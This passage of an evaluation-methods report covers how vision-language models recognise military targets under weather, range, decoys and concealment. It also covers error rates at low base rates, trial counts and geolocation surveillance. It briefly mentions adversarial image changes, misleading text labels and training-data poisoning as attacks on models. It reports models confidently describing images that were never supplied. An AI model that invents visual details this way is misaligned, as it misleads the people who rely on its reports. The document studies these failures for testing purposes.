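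Both figures are old. The 2021 program was an experiment, and Maven's detectors have had more than two years of further training since the Bloomberg report. Public accounts of Maven from 2026 mostly give numbers of users, detections and targets struck, and no newer accuracy figure seems to be available. It would be wrong to cite 60 per cent as Maven's current performance, or to assume that its accuracy in snow has improved.

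### Vision-language models on hidden and distant vehicles

VLMs may do better because they learn from hundreds of millions of varied images, so no single scene can dominate their training. But those images come mostly from the internet, where photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, in focus and in good light.

The Dutch research organisation TNO tested how well CLIP-style models classify partly hidden military vehicles (Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, 2025). The researchers collected about 50 public photographs of each of 18 vehicles and covered between 0 and 100 per cent of each image with grey. Some of the grey was in large blocks, as when a vehicle drives out from behind a building, and the rest was in small scattered marks that imitated rain or snow.

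Scattered marks reduced accuracy far more than blocks did. One model was 81 per cent accurate on clean images. Its accuracy fell by 22 percentage points when vertical bars hid about 80 per cent of the picture, but by 60 points when simulated rain hid the same amount. A plausible reason is that bars leave whole parts of the vehicle intact, such as a turret or a row of wheels, while rain breaks up every part. Heat maps for one example image suggested that even light rain shifted another model's attention towards the background.

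Van Woerden and colleagues then trained a model on 16 images of each vehicle, to see whether fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) would help. They summarised robustness as the normalised area under the curve, or NAUC:

NAUC = (average accuracy over all levels of covering) / (accuracy on clean images)

A model that never loses accuracy scores 100 per cent. Because the formula divides by clean accuracy, a model can get a lower NAUC just by improving on clean images. Multiplying the published NAUC by the published clean accuracy gives the average accuracy under snow, shown in the last column below.

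| Training on the 18 vehicles | Accuracy on clean images | NAUC under simulated snow | Average accuracy under snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30% |
| Final layer only | 84.0% | 36.0% | 30% |
| All layers | 93.3% | 44.5% | 42% |

Training only the final layer raised accuracy by 28 percentage points on clean images but did not improve average accuracy in snow. With snow covering 30 per cent of the image, the fine-tuned model scored 43.1 per cent, compared with 49.1 per cent for the original. A force that tested only clean images would have seen a large improvement and fielded a model that was worse in moderate snow. The model with all its layers trained was at least as accurate as the original at every level of snow. Its NAUC was lower because of the division used to calculate that measure, so the apparent trade-off between accuracy and robustness is mostly an artefact when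 all layers are trained, though it is real when only the final layer is trained.

These were single runs with artificial snow. The photographs came from public sources, so some of them may have been in the models' pretraining data. Larger and better-trained models lost less accuracy, but under rain or snow even the largest kept, on average, only about 70 per cent of its accuracy on clean images.

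Distance is harder to fix with training, because a distant vehicle covers fewer pixels. Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, tested generative VLMs for the US Army Research Laboratory and Johns Hopkins University. "Zero-shot" means the models had no training on the task. An ordinary detector drew a box around anything that might be a vehicle, and the VLM then named what was in the box. Part of the test used 2,595 images of eight types of military vehicle at distances of 1,000 to 5,000 metres.

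GPT-4o, which chose from a list of names after describing the vehicle, scored 73.6 per cent at 1,000 metres and 73.5 per cent at 2,000, but 36.4 per cent between 3,000 and 5,000 metres. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed much the same pattern. A test that stopped at 2,000 metres would have missed this drop in accuracy. Ranasinghe and colleagues give no score for human analysts on the same images, so it is unclear how much of the loss was avoidable.

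The VLMs' advantage over an ordinary detector was also smaller on thermal images than on visible-light images. Simulated rain lowered most models' scores by only a few points on a set of 200 computer-generated desert scenes. But in another instance of the grass problem, GPT-4o labelled a tank in heavy rain a boat and fluently justified the label by citing the curved hull and the surrounding water.

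All three of these models date from 2024, and newer ones would very likely score higher at short range. Improvement is harder to predict when the vehicle is only a few blurred pixels, because the image gives even a better model less information. The scoring of open questions was also lenient. Ranasinghe and colleagues treated the word a model used most often for each class as the correct name for that class, so a consistent mistake could count as a correct answer.

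### Vision-language models on radar and satellite images

On MSTAR, a VLM has matched, or nearly matched, older neural networks built for radar images. In *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open model of 7.6 billion parameters by adding 4.2 million trainable ones. The model named the vehicle correctly in up to 98 per cent of test images. Versions that wrote a short fixed description, such as "a tracked medium main battle tank", were right 97.7 per cent of the time on average.

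Despite the paper's title, the 98 per cent does not measure question answering. When Ramirez and colleagues asked the captioning models "Is this vehicle wheeled or tracked?", the models almost always returned one of the memorised captions. Fine-tuning had taught them eleven labels (the ten vehicles and a simple test shape) and suppressed their ability to answer questions, which is the main reason to use a VLM.

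The test set was also about as easy as any that MSTAR offers. It had one vehicle of each type, the same one used in training, seen from an angle only two degrees different. It included no new variants, concealment, steep angles or new scenery. Ramirez and colleagues saved the model at several points during training and took the 98 per cent figure from the version that did best on the test images. The later versions averaged 95.8 per cent. They warn that a version chosen this way may not do as well on new data.

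Most of the errors involved two vehicles, the BMP-2 and the BTR-70. Their images came from a different site than most of the others, and the team had converted them with a different program. Ramirez and colleagues suspect that the model had learned traces left by image compression. One late version also invented vehicles, which a detector with a fixed list of classes cannot do. One was a "D-72", apparently a cross between the D7 bulldozer and the T-72 tank.

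Models without radar training do very badly at matching radar images with captions. Ma, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SARVLM*, gave models 5,000 radar images and 5,000 captions and measured how often the right match appeared among the first one, five or ten results. CLIP-style models trained on photographs or optical satellite images averaged under 1 per cent. Ma and colleagues' own model, trained on more than a million radar image-caption pairs, averaged about 30 per cent. The gap is too large to be explained by the difficulty of the task, in which many captions resemble one another.

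Without training on the vehicles in MSTAR, the same model scored 60.5 per cent, only about ten percentage points above chance. Ma and colleagues describe this as "Top-5" accuracy, meaning that the right answer was among the model's first five choices. MSTAR has ten classes, so five random choices would include the right one half the time. A model trained on optical satellite images scored 60.1 per cent, so by this measure radar training added almost nothing to the recognition of new vehicles.

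Optical satellite images are closer to the images VLMs are trained on. *RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 VLMs on 10,738 images of military sites in 24 countries, including airfields, ports, radar stations and launch sites. Most questions offered four answers, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. The best model overall, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 71.4 per cent.

Scores varied much more by task than that average suggests. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 93 per cent of questions about the relative position of two objects, but only 59 per cent of those that asked it to count. When Lai and colleagues asked for a box around a described object, GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 49.9 per cent, and the runner-up scored 25.8 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash and several strong Qwen models scored exactly zero on this task, which seems more likely to reflect coordinates in a format that the scoring program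 did not expect than an inability to locate objects. GPT-5.4 may also have had an advantage, because Lai and colleagues used it to draft the descriptions, which people then checked.

On images with added noise or a missing patch, the best models scored around 80 per cent and the average model about 55 per cent. Lai and colleagues give no score for the same questions on the clean images, so we cannot tell how much the noise lowered accuracy. They also used noise that is easy to generate by computer rather than haze, low sun or thin cloud. Although the benchmark is a fair guide to which tasks are hard, it is therefore a poor guide to how a model's accuracy changes with the weather.

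None of these tests shows that VLMs avoid the drop in accuracy that earlier detectors showed outside test conditions. VLMs need far fewer labelled examples than those detectors, and the larger ones are better at recognising partly hidden objects. But accuracy has usually dropped when a test varied the distance, the cover or the sensor, and the test with the best headline score kept conditions almost constant. The newest models may do better, but nobody appears to have published tests of them on military vehicles across these conditions.

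### Decoys, camouflage and manipulation

Besides the difficulties caused by nature and careless data collection, an enemy creates others on purpose. In August 2022 The Washington Post reported that wooden copies of American rocket launchers in Ukraine had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles.

A good decoy has the visual features of a launcher, so a model that has learned those features well will label it a launcher. More training on real launchers won't help. Telling the two apart usually requires information from outside the single image, such as the object's temperature, its radar echo, or the fact that it never moves and no crew visits it. Testers should therefore include decoys and count it as an error when the model labels one a launcher. They should also record which kinds of sensor data the system received besides images.

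Camouflage causes models to miss targets. Netting and foliage break up an outline in many small places at once, and van Woerden and colleagues found that this kind of dispersed covering reduced the accuracy of CLIP models most. Dispersed covering over a whole photograph only roughly approximates a net over a vehicle, so a force would need images of its own vehicles under its own nets.

Researchers have shown many times that small, deliberate changes to an object or an image can flip a neural network's answer while a person notices little or nothing. Li and colleagues note that neural networks used with radar share this weakness. VLMs can also be misled by text in an image because they read it. In 2021 OpenAI found that CLIP identified an apple as an iPod when it had a handwritten "iPod" label stuck on it. An enemy might also tamper with training images, which is a particular concern for models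 that learned from the open internet. How well such attacks work outdoors, at long range and against a model that the attacker cannot examine is much less certain than laboratory results suggest.

Average accuracy can also overstate how well a model will perform against an opponent. Suppose a model identifies every target correctly in 19 of 20 equally common conditions and none in the last. Its average accuracy is 95 per cent. Bad weather would produce the last condition one time in twenty, but an enemy who discovers it will produce it every time. Against such threats, the lowest score in a test report matters more than the average, and a separate team should test the system by trying to fool it.

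### Conditions a test report should cover

Weapons reviewers need a separate result for each condition. The table below is a sample form for a VLM that labels military objects. Testers should include the number of images, false positives and misses with every result, since a small or unbalanced sample can make any result look better than it is. Scores for human analysts on the same images would show whether a poor result is due to the model or the images.

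Nobody can test every combination of conditions, because ten conditions with three settings each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. A practical compromise is to vary each condition on its own, then test the combinations that the force expects to meet, such as snow with a steep angle and partial cover. Untested conditions should stay in the table, marked "not tested", so that a legal reviewer or commander can see the gap.

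| Condition | What the report should state | Results to put side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Types and models of sensor in the training and test images | Each sensor separately, including any that the model did not train on |
| Viewing angle | Training angles for each type of object | Accuracy by distance from the nearest training angle |
| Range | Metres to the object and its length in pixels | Accuracy in each distance band, up to the point where analysts also fail |
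| Scenery | Places and seasons in the training and test images | Familiar places and new ones; the whole image, the object alone and the background alone |
| Weather and light | Conditions at the time of each image, and whether they were real or simulated | Clear weather against haze, rain, snow and darkness, for the same objects |
| Concealment | Type of cover and share of the object hidden | No cover, solid cover, and nets or foliage |
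| Variants | Number of individual vehicles of each type | Vehicles from the training set and new ones; turned turrets, open hatches and damage |
| Unlisted objects | Civilian and military objects outside the tested classes | How often the model gives them a listed name, and how often it declines to answer |
| Decoys and manipulation | What the testers tried, and how much they knew about the model | Accuracy with and without deception, with the worst result shown separately |
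| Software and wording | Model version, image tiling and exact prompt | Before and after each update; the tested prompt and analysts' own phrasing |

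## Error rates, rare targets and the number of trials needed

Calling a model "95 per cent accurate" can mean that it finds 95 per cent of the targets, that 95 per cent of the objects it flags are targets, or that 95 per cent of all its answers are right. When targets are rare, as they usually are in searches of military imagery, these three measures can differ by a factor of ten for the same model.

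Suppose, with invented numbers, that a force searches images of 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are rocket launchers. The model flags 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other vehicles. The error table for this search looks like this:

| | Flagged as a launcher | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 19 true positives (TP) | 1 false negative (FN) | 20 |
| Other vehicle | 200 false positives (FP) | 9,780 true negatives (TN) | 9,980 |

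The usual measures all come from these four cells:

- sensitivity, or recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 19 / 20 = 95%
- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 200 / 9,980 = 2%
- precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 19 / 219 = 9%
- accuracy = (TP + TN) / all vehicles = 9,799 / 10,000 = 98%

An analyst who opens a flagged image has only a 9 per cent chance of seeing a launcher, although a brochure could truthfully give the figure of 95 or 98 per cent. Accuracy is the least useful of the four measures here, because software that never flagged anything would be 99.8 per cent accurate.

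People have produced similar results without software. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 Iraqi mobile Scud launchers. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, quoted on PBS Frontline's *ss-1 scud* page, concluded that most, if not all, of the objects they hit were decoys, tanker trucks or other objects that looked like launchers on the sensors. The precision of those reports was therefore close to zero.

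### Precision depends on how rare the targets are

Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, writes precision in terms of the sensitivity s, the false-positive rate q and the base rate π, which is the share of real targets among everything the system looks at:

precision = sπ / [sπ + q(1 − π)]

The next table keeps the model the same (s = 95 per cent, q = 2 per cent) and changes only the number of launchers.

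| Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 20 | 19 | 200 | 9% |
| 2 | 2 | 200 | 1% |

Testers like the first row because a test set that is half launchers measures sensitivity efficiently. But its 98 per cent precision is of almost no use to a commander planning a search in which one vehicle in 500 is a launcher. A test report should give sensitivity and the false-positive rate, so that the force can calculate precision from its own estimate of the base rate. That estimate will be rough, so a range is better than a single figure.

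Rearranging the formula gives the false-positive rate that a desired precision α requires:

q ≤ s × π / (1 − π) × (1 − α) / α

For 90 per cent precision in the launcher search, q must be at most 0.95 × 20/9,980 × 1/9, or about 0.021 per cent. This means the model can wrongly flag at most about 2 of the 9,980 other vehicles, where it now flags 200. Experience in computer security suggests that this will be hard to achieve. Researchers there have known since 2000 that detecting rare attacks requires very low false-alarm rates. Yet Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around one in a hundred, and only rare exceptions reached one in a thousand.

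Raising the base rate may be easier than improving the model. If radar or intercepted signals first narrow the search to places where one vehicle in ten is a launcher, the unimproved model has a precision of 84 per cent, but the force misses any launchers outside those places.

Readers also have to check what "false positive rate" means in each report. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) gives a rate of 69 per cent for OWLv2, the best of five detectors. OWLv2 drew 21,408 correct boxes and 47,058 wrong ones, so this is the share of its boxes that were wrong, or one minus precision. A false positive rate in the standard sense requires a count of true negatives, but an aerial photograph has no natural number of places where a detector correctly drew no box. False alarms per image or per square kilometre are better measures. OWLv2 drew about 13 wrong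 boxes per image.

### Trading false alarms for misses

Raising a detector's score threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses. The receiver operating characteristic, or detection/false-alarm curve, plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The 95 per cent sensitivity and 2 per cent false-positive rate in the example are one point on such a curve.

If the scores of launchers and of other vehicles follow two bell curves of equal width, the plot has a simple formula, which Shulman (2026) uses in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, a study of drone detection by radio:

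s = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + d)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The example's rates of 95 and 2 per cent imply that d is about 3.7. Real scores rarely follow bell curves exactly, so the table below is only a guide to how many more targets the model would miss at a higher threshold.

| False-positive rate | Launchers found, out of 20 | False alarms | Precision |
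|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 | 200 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 17 | 50 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 15 | 10 | 59% |
| 0.011% | 10 | 1 | 90% |

The model can reach 90 per cent precision without improvement, but it would then miss half the launchers. A contract that specified only precision would allow this. Tsourveloudis found a more extreme case in another detector, Grounding DINO. With one style of prompt, it reached 92.6 per cent precision but found only 2.3 per cent of the objects.

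Generative VLMs often provide only one point on the curve. The two that Bekhouche, Zidi and colleagues (2026) tested in *WasteBench*, a benchmark for finding rubbish in images, returned boxes without confidence scores, so there was no threshold to adjust. *A Simple Aerial Detection Baseline of Multimodal Language Models* (2025) argues that comparisons between models can leave confidence out, since confidence is only a by-product of how detectors work. That is reasonable for ranking models, but a force may want few misses when it searches an archive and few false alarms when it nominates targets, and one fixed point can't meet both needs.

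Developers can sometimes recover a confidence score. *DetPO* (2026) tried several methods on Qwen3-VL, an open model, and compared them by mean average precision, which is higher when a detector ranks its correct boxes above its wrong ones. Confidence scores from the model's own output probabilities gave 21.6 out of 100, and those from a separate image-text model gave 16.4. Testers can draw a curve from any score that ranks launchers above other vehicles, even if the score is not accurate as a probability.

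### How many error-free trials a low rate needs

Suppose a developer offers an improved model that still finds 95 per cent of launchers, with a false-positive rate below 0.021 per cent. To check the second claim, testers show the model n vehicles that are not launchers, and it flags none. If its true false-positive rate is p, the probability of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

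(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths. After 100 operations without a death, the true death rate could still be 3 per cent.

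An upper bound of 0.021 per cent on the false-alarm rate requires a test of roughly 14,000 vehicles (3 / 0.00021) with no false alarms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that zero failures in only 520 trials gives an upper bound of 0.57 per cent. In the launcher search, that rate would produce 57 false alarms alongside 19 launchers, so a model with a perfect score on 520 vehicles could still be wrong in three out of four alerts.

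Even a good model can fail a test of 14,000 vehicles that allows no false alarms. If its true false-alarm rate is half the permitted rate, it will still flag at least one vehicle, and so fail, 78 per cent of the time. To allow one false alarm and keep the same bound, testers need about 22,000 vehicles. To allow two, they need about 30,000.

Sensitivity has to be measured on a separate sample of launchers. If a model finds 19 of 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 75 to almost 100 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses no more than one launcher in twenty, testers need 59 launchers and no misses. That is far fewer than the 14,000 other vehicles, but launchers are much harder to find. A day of traffic in a country that has no rocket launchers supplies thousands of vehicles that are certainly not launchers, although the roads and lorries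 may differ from those where the model will be used. Few forces can photograph 59 different enemy launchers and independently confirm the identity of each.

### What counts as one trial

The derivation multiplies (1 − p) by itself n times, which is valid only if the trials are independent. A drone that circles one parked lorry for ten minutes, filming at 25 frames per second, records 15,000 frames. That is more than the 14,000 trials needed, but the frames are not independent. A model that gets the first frame right will very probably get the second right, because the lorry, the background and the light are the same.

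Kaur uses a standard correction, the design effect, to estimate how many independent trials a set of related images is worth:

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of images in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. For example, 14,000 frames from 140 clips of 100 frames each, with a ρ of 0.5, are equivalent to about 277 independent trials, which raises the upper bound from 0.021 to 1.1 per cent. If ρ is 1, each clip counts as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out, and the test has only 140 independent trials.

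Kaur warns that the correction is approximate and prefers to model the grouping statistically. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) supports this preference. Of the methods it compared on simulated test questions that came in groups, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave reliable error bars at every sample size. If ρ is unknown, counting clips instead of frames is crude but safe, provided the clips show different vehicles and scenes.

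Splitting related images between the training and test data causes a separate problem, because the model can then score well by recognising the scene. Shulman measured this effect on DroneRF, a public set of radio recordings that researchers cut into short segments. When segments of the same recording were in both the training and test data, software for telling two types of drone apart had an F1 score of 0.74. When Shulman held out whole recordings, the score fell to 0.46, about what guessing would achieve. The dataset has many segments but only four independent recordings of each of the two drones. Drone video has the same weakness. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (Patil, Jain and Krishnan, 2026) found many near-duplicates of training images in random test splits of VisDrone, a widely used aerial dataset.

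The effect is not always that large. Bekhouche and colleagues found 37 groups of identical images on both sides of a split in one of their datasets, and removing the affected test images did not lower the score. But nobody can know the size of the effect before checking, so a test report should say how many separate vehicles, places and days the images come from.

The choice of negatives matters as much as their number. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) asked VLMs questions that wrongly assumed some object was in the picture. Accuracy was 29 percentage points lower when the absent object resembled something visible than when it was an ordinary absent object. Suppose that 480 of the 9,980 other vehicles in the launcher search are lorries carrying pipes or cranes, and that the model flags 30 per cent of these but only 0.6 per cent of the rest, which still gives about 200 false alarms in total. A test on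 ordinary traffic would give a false-alarm rate of 0.6 per cent, but the rate would be much higher near a building site, where such lorries are common.

Prompts can also make the negatives too easy. When Tsourveloudis gave Grounding DINO a list of all 80 object classes in the dataset, its precision was 11 per cent. Precision was about 70 per cent when the list named only the classes present in each image, information that an analyst in the field does not have.

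Each operating condition needs its own count, since accuracy can fall sharply when the angle or the weather changes. If testers spread 14,000 independent negatives evenly over ten conditions, each condition gets 1,400, and a test with no false alarms gives an upper bound of 0.21 per cent on the false-alarm rate. At that rate, fewer than half the alerts in the launcher search might be right. Meeting the original standard in all ten conditions would require 140,000 vehicles. Testers could pool only conditions they have good reason to think equivalent, such as two similar cameras.

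### Synthetic images

Computer-generated images could supply the number of trials needed. Developers can render a launcher under any camouflage net, at any angle and in any weather, and they know the ground truth because they placed the launcher. They can also vary one condition at a time, which is nearly impossible in the field.

More renderings reduce only the sampling error, though. If the software draws camouflage nets that are easier to see through than real ones, the measured error rate will be biased by the same amount after a million images as after a thousand. Renderings can also lack independence, since ten thousand images made from three digital launchers and five landscapes share most of their content.

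Developers already mix synthetic and real images in their tests. *DroneGround* (2026) used 3,500 synthetic and real images to test a VLM that identifies what a drone is carrying. It reports an F1 score of 96.3 per cent for the VLM, compared with 82.5 per cent for a detector with seven fixed classes. This is decent evidence that the VLM is better than the detector, but weaker evidence of how often the VLM will be wrong about real drones, because the score combines both kinds of image and good results on the synthetic ones could offset poor results on the real ones.

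Anthropic similarly relies on results from its own simulations to show how models compare and improve. In *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), language models wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle. The company notes that the simulation's simple graphics make the task easier in some ways and harder in others, since camouflage is easier to achieve in simulation.

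Synthetic images are therefore most useful for finding failures. If a model mislabels a rendered crane lorry at dusk, testers know which real photographs to collect. Before giving any weight to an error-free synthetic result, testers should render copies of some real scenes and check that the model makes the same errors on both versions. Even then, the rendered images should not count towards the 14,000.

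### A missed launcher and a struck bus

Two models that each made 11 errors in a search of 10,000 vehicles would both be 99.89 per cent accurate, even if one missed ten launchers and wrongly flagged one bus while the other missed one launcher and wrongly flagged ten buses.

Decision theory would compare them by expected cost:

cost = c_M × FN + c_F × FP

c_M is the average cost of a missed launcher and c_F that of a false alarm. The first model is better if c_F is larger than c_M, and otherwise the second is. Neither cost is a property of the model. A missed launcher may fire on a city that night, or another sensor may find it within the hour. A flagged bus may be full of passengers when a missile hits it, or an analyst may dismiss it in seconds, so c_F depends on how well people check the alerts. The F1 score avoids these questions by giving every miss and every false alarm the same weight,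 which is hard to defend for launchers and buses.

Better weights for misses and false alarms would solve only part of the problem, because under the duty to verify, finding nine more launchers does not excuse striking a bus that nobody checked. A force should therefore set a separate limit for each type of error and list the false alarms by what the objects really were. If 200 false alarms are all burnt-out lorries, they waste time and perhaps munitions. If ten of them are ambulances, the model has a different problem, which the list would show but the false-positive rate would not.

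*Testing the Limits* (2026), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, warns that turning context-dependent judgements into numerical thresholds can narrow commanders' judgement. The warning applies most strongly to a single weighted score, which hides the trade-off that separate counts would let the commander see.

Unequal costs also affect how much testing is enough. Kaur, writing about harmful answers from chatbots, considers a regulator for whom approving an unsafe model is L times as costly as delaying a safe one. If the odds that the model is unsafe are O₀ before the test, a clean result must multiply them by a factor no larger than

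τ = 1 / (L × O₀)

With L at 100 and even odds beforehand, the test must cut the odds a hundredfold. It then takes 9,204 trials without a failure to distinguish a model that fails once in 1,000 trials from one that fails half as often. At the launcher search's rate of 0.02 per cent, the same formula gives about 46,000 trials, three times as many as the rule of three. The rule of three is based only on how unlikely a bad model would be to produce a result with no failures. Kaur's formula also accounts for how likely a somewhat better model would be to produce the same result.

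### Headline scores in surveillance

The same arithmetic applies to searches for people, but with larger numbers. Leaked slides from the US National Security Agency, *skynet courier detection via machine learning*, describe how it looked for al-Qaeda couriers by their patterns of mobile phone use in Pakistan. The software had a false-positive rate of 0.18 per cent when it missed half the couriers. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) noted that this rate would wrongly flag about 99,000 people across the 55 million phones scanned. More training data lowered the rate to 0.008 per cent, or about 4,400 people. If there were, hypothetically, 1,000 couriers to find, only about one alert in ten would be right even at the lower rate.

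These totals do not show how many people the agency pursued, because it also ranked the phones and could have looked only at the top few hundred. The agency had much less evidence on misses than on false alarms, since it could test on 100,000 random phones but only seven known couriers. Finding three or four of the seven is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 10 to 90 per cent.

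VLMs extend this kind of search to photographs. In September 2026 Anthropic published a test in which models had to say where 6,000 Flickr photographs were taken, without search tools or location data. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a median error of 37 kilometres. Top players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing locations from street images, have a median error of 151 kilometres, but on different pictures. Anthropic concluded that frontier models are approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photographs.

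The model placed 23.7 per cent of photographs within one kilometre of their true location, which is the more relevant figure for someone who wants to find a person. A circle with a one-kilometre radius covers just over three square kilometres, which in a city can contain tens of thousands of people.

The median error is a poor guide to the share of photographs a model places within one kilometre. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, had almost identical median errors of 384 and 385 kilometres, but Sonnet 5 placed 9.9 per cent of the photographs within one kilometre, while Kimi K3 placed 16.7 per cent. The median also doesn't show how large the worst errors are. Given a photograph of a pub in Cape Town, two of Anthropic's models associated it with a better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand, and one answered Melbourne and the other Wellington.

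Anthropic first removed pictures that nobody could locate, such as extreme close-ups. That makes sense for measuring ability, but an intelligence service can't filter its material as easily. If half of its photographs contained no usable clues, the share that the best model placed within one kilometre would fall to about 12 per cent, and the model might still name a place for every photograph.

Anthropic ran the test to measure how useful models could be to people misusing them for surveillance. For that purpose 23.7 per cent is alarmingly high, because a stalker with several photographs of one person needs only one good answer. A force that must justify a raid on a particular house needs to know which quarter of the answers to trust, and it cannot learn that from the median or the share within one kilometre. Anthropic says the test does not closely represent locating someone in near-real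 time on a thinly populated battlefield.

A companion test shows that lucky guesses can be counted as successes. Models, this time with a search tool, used a week of posts from each of 1,697 Twitter users to try to work out where they lived. At least one of six models reliably placed 135 of the users within one kilometre of home. Anthropic judged that 23 of those successes were mostly luck, because a model had named the centre of a city and the user lived nearby.

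## Testing whether an answer comes from the image

An error table does not distinguish a lucky guess from a correct reading of the image. A detector takes only pixels as input, though it may rely on those that show the grass rather than the tank. A VLM can also answer from the wording of the question, text the user pastes in, or what its language model learned in training, regardless of what the image shows.

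*Believing Is Seeing* (2026) tested eleven open models on images that contradicted what the models had learned to expect, and the models often answered from expectation instead of from the image. Blurring the image made them rely on the image less, whether the expectation was weak or strong. This is a problem for reconnaissance, where analysts most want help with hazy or distant images.

A question can also suggest its own answer. "What type of launcher is parked behind the barn?" implies that there is a launcher and that it is behind the barn. Text that arrives with the image, such as an outdated database label, can have the same effect, and so can a user's arguments. *Evaluating and Enhancing Negation Comprehension in Remote Sensing MLLMs* (Han, Wang et al., 2026) cites earlier tests in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 hallucinated when users pressed them with misleading denials.

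### What models answer when the picture is missing

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, and sent them with no picture attached to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60 per cent of the time. When the prompt included standard benchmark instructions, most models did so 90 to 100 per cent of the time. Some descriptions included car number plates. If an image failed to upload in a targeting system, the model's output could still look like an ordinary report.

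Asadi and colleagues also ran four commercial models on six well-known benchmarks without the images or video. The models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their normal accuracy on average, but some of that comes from guessing. On one of the benchmarks, which consists of yes/no questions, a model that scored 65 per cent with the images and guessed at random without them would keep 77 per cent of its accuracy. But guessing cannot explain why a small text-only model, trained on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on test questions it had not seen. The model could evidently infer many of the answers from the wording of the questions.

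Other questions are much harder to answer without the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) asked six open models questions about 540 images but withheld the images, and accuracy fell to between 1 and 9 per cent. A model's accuracy without images therefore depends heavily on the test, so a force has to measure it on its own questions.

*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, May 2026) examined which part of a picture a model needs. It tested seven open models, mainly on yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Without the photograph, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, the level of chance, so the models were using the photograph when they had it. With three quarters of it blacked out, they still scored 76 to 81 per cent.

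Lan and colleagues then took photographs that did contain the object and removed only the object. They blacked out its exact pixels, blacked out the rectangle around it, or used an image editor to replace it with something unrelated. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for the six models tested on all three edits. Only the first column of figures should be high.

| Model | Original photograph | Object's pixels black | Rectangle black | Object replaced |
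|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |

The figures for blacked-out pixels are weaker evidence than they look, because a dog-shaped black silhouette is still good evidence of a dog. A person might also guess that a black rectangle over a baseball player's hand hides a glove. Replacing the object is the fairest of the three edits, because the photograph then clearly shows something else in its place. The models still answered that the missing object was present in 27 to 63 per cent of cases, apparently because it suited the rest of the scene.

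### Four faults that need separate scores

A model may invent an object, put a real object in the wrong place, overlook something visible, or give a reason that had nothing to do with its answer. A single "hallucination rate" combines these faults, although they have different consequences and remedies.

Vision-language models often invent details when they answer questions about overhead imagery. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Clearly without Training*, gave eight models 371 questions about aerial and satellite images and had three AI judges compare the answers and reasoning with the images. Depending on the model, 47 to 61 per cent of responses contained at least one unsupported statement, including 47 per cent for GPT-4o, 49 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 56 for Claude 3.7. The most common errors were about what an object was or whether it existed. These rates are a poor way to rank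 models, because LLaVA-1.5, a small model from 2023, did as well as GPT-4o. Models that write more may have higher rates because they have more chances to be wrong.

A model that misplaces a real object can send a weapon to the building next door. *GeoScope* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the direction from one object to another, with both objects already marked by boxes on the image. Qwen3-VL-8B answered only about two thirds of the questions correctly, although a few lines of code could calculate the direction from the boxes. The Army Research Laboratory study could not reveal this fault because an ordinary detector supplied the boxes.

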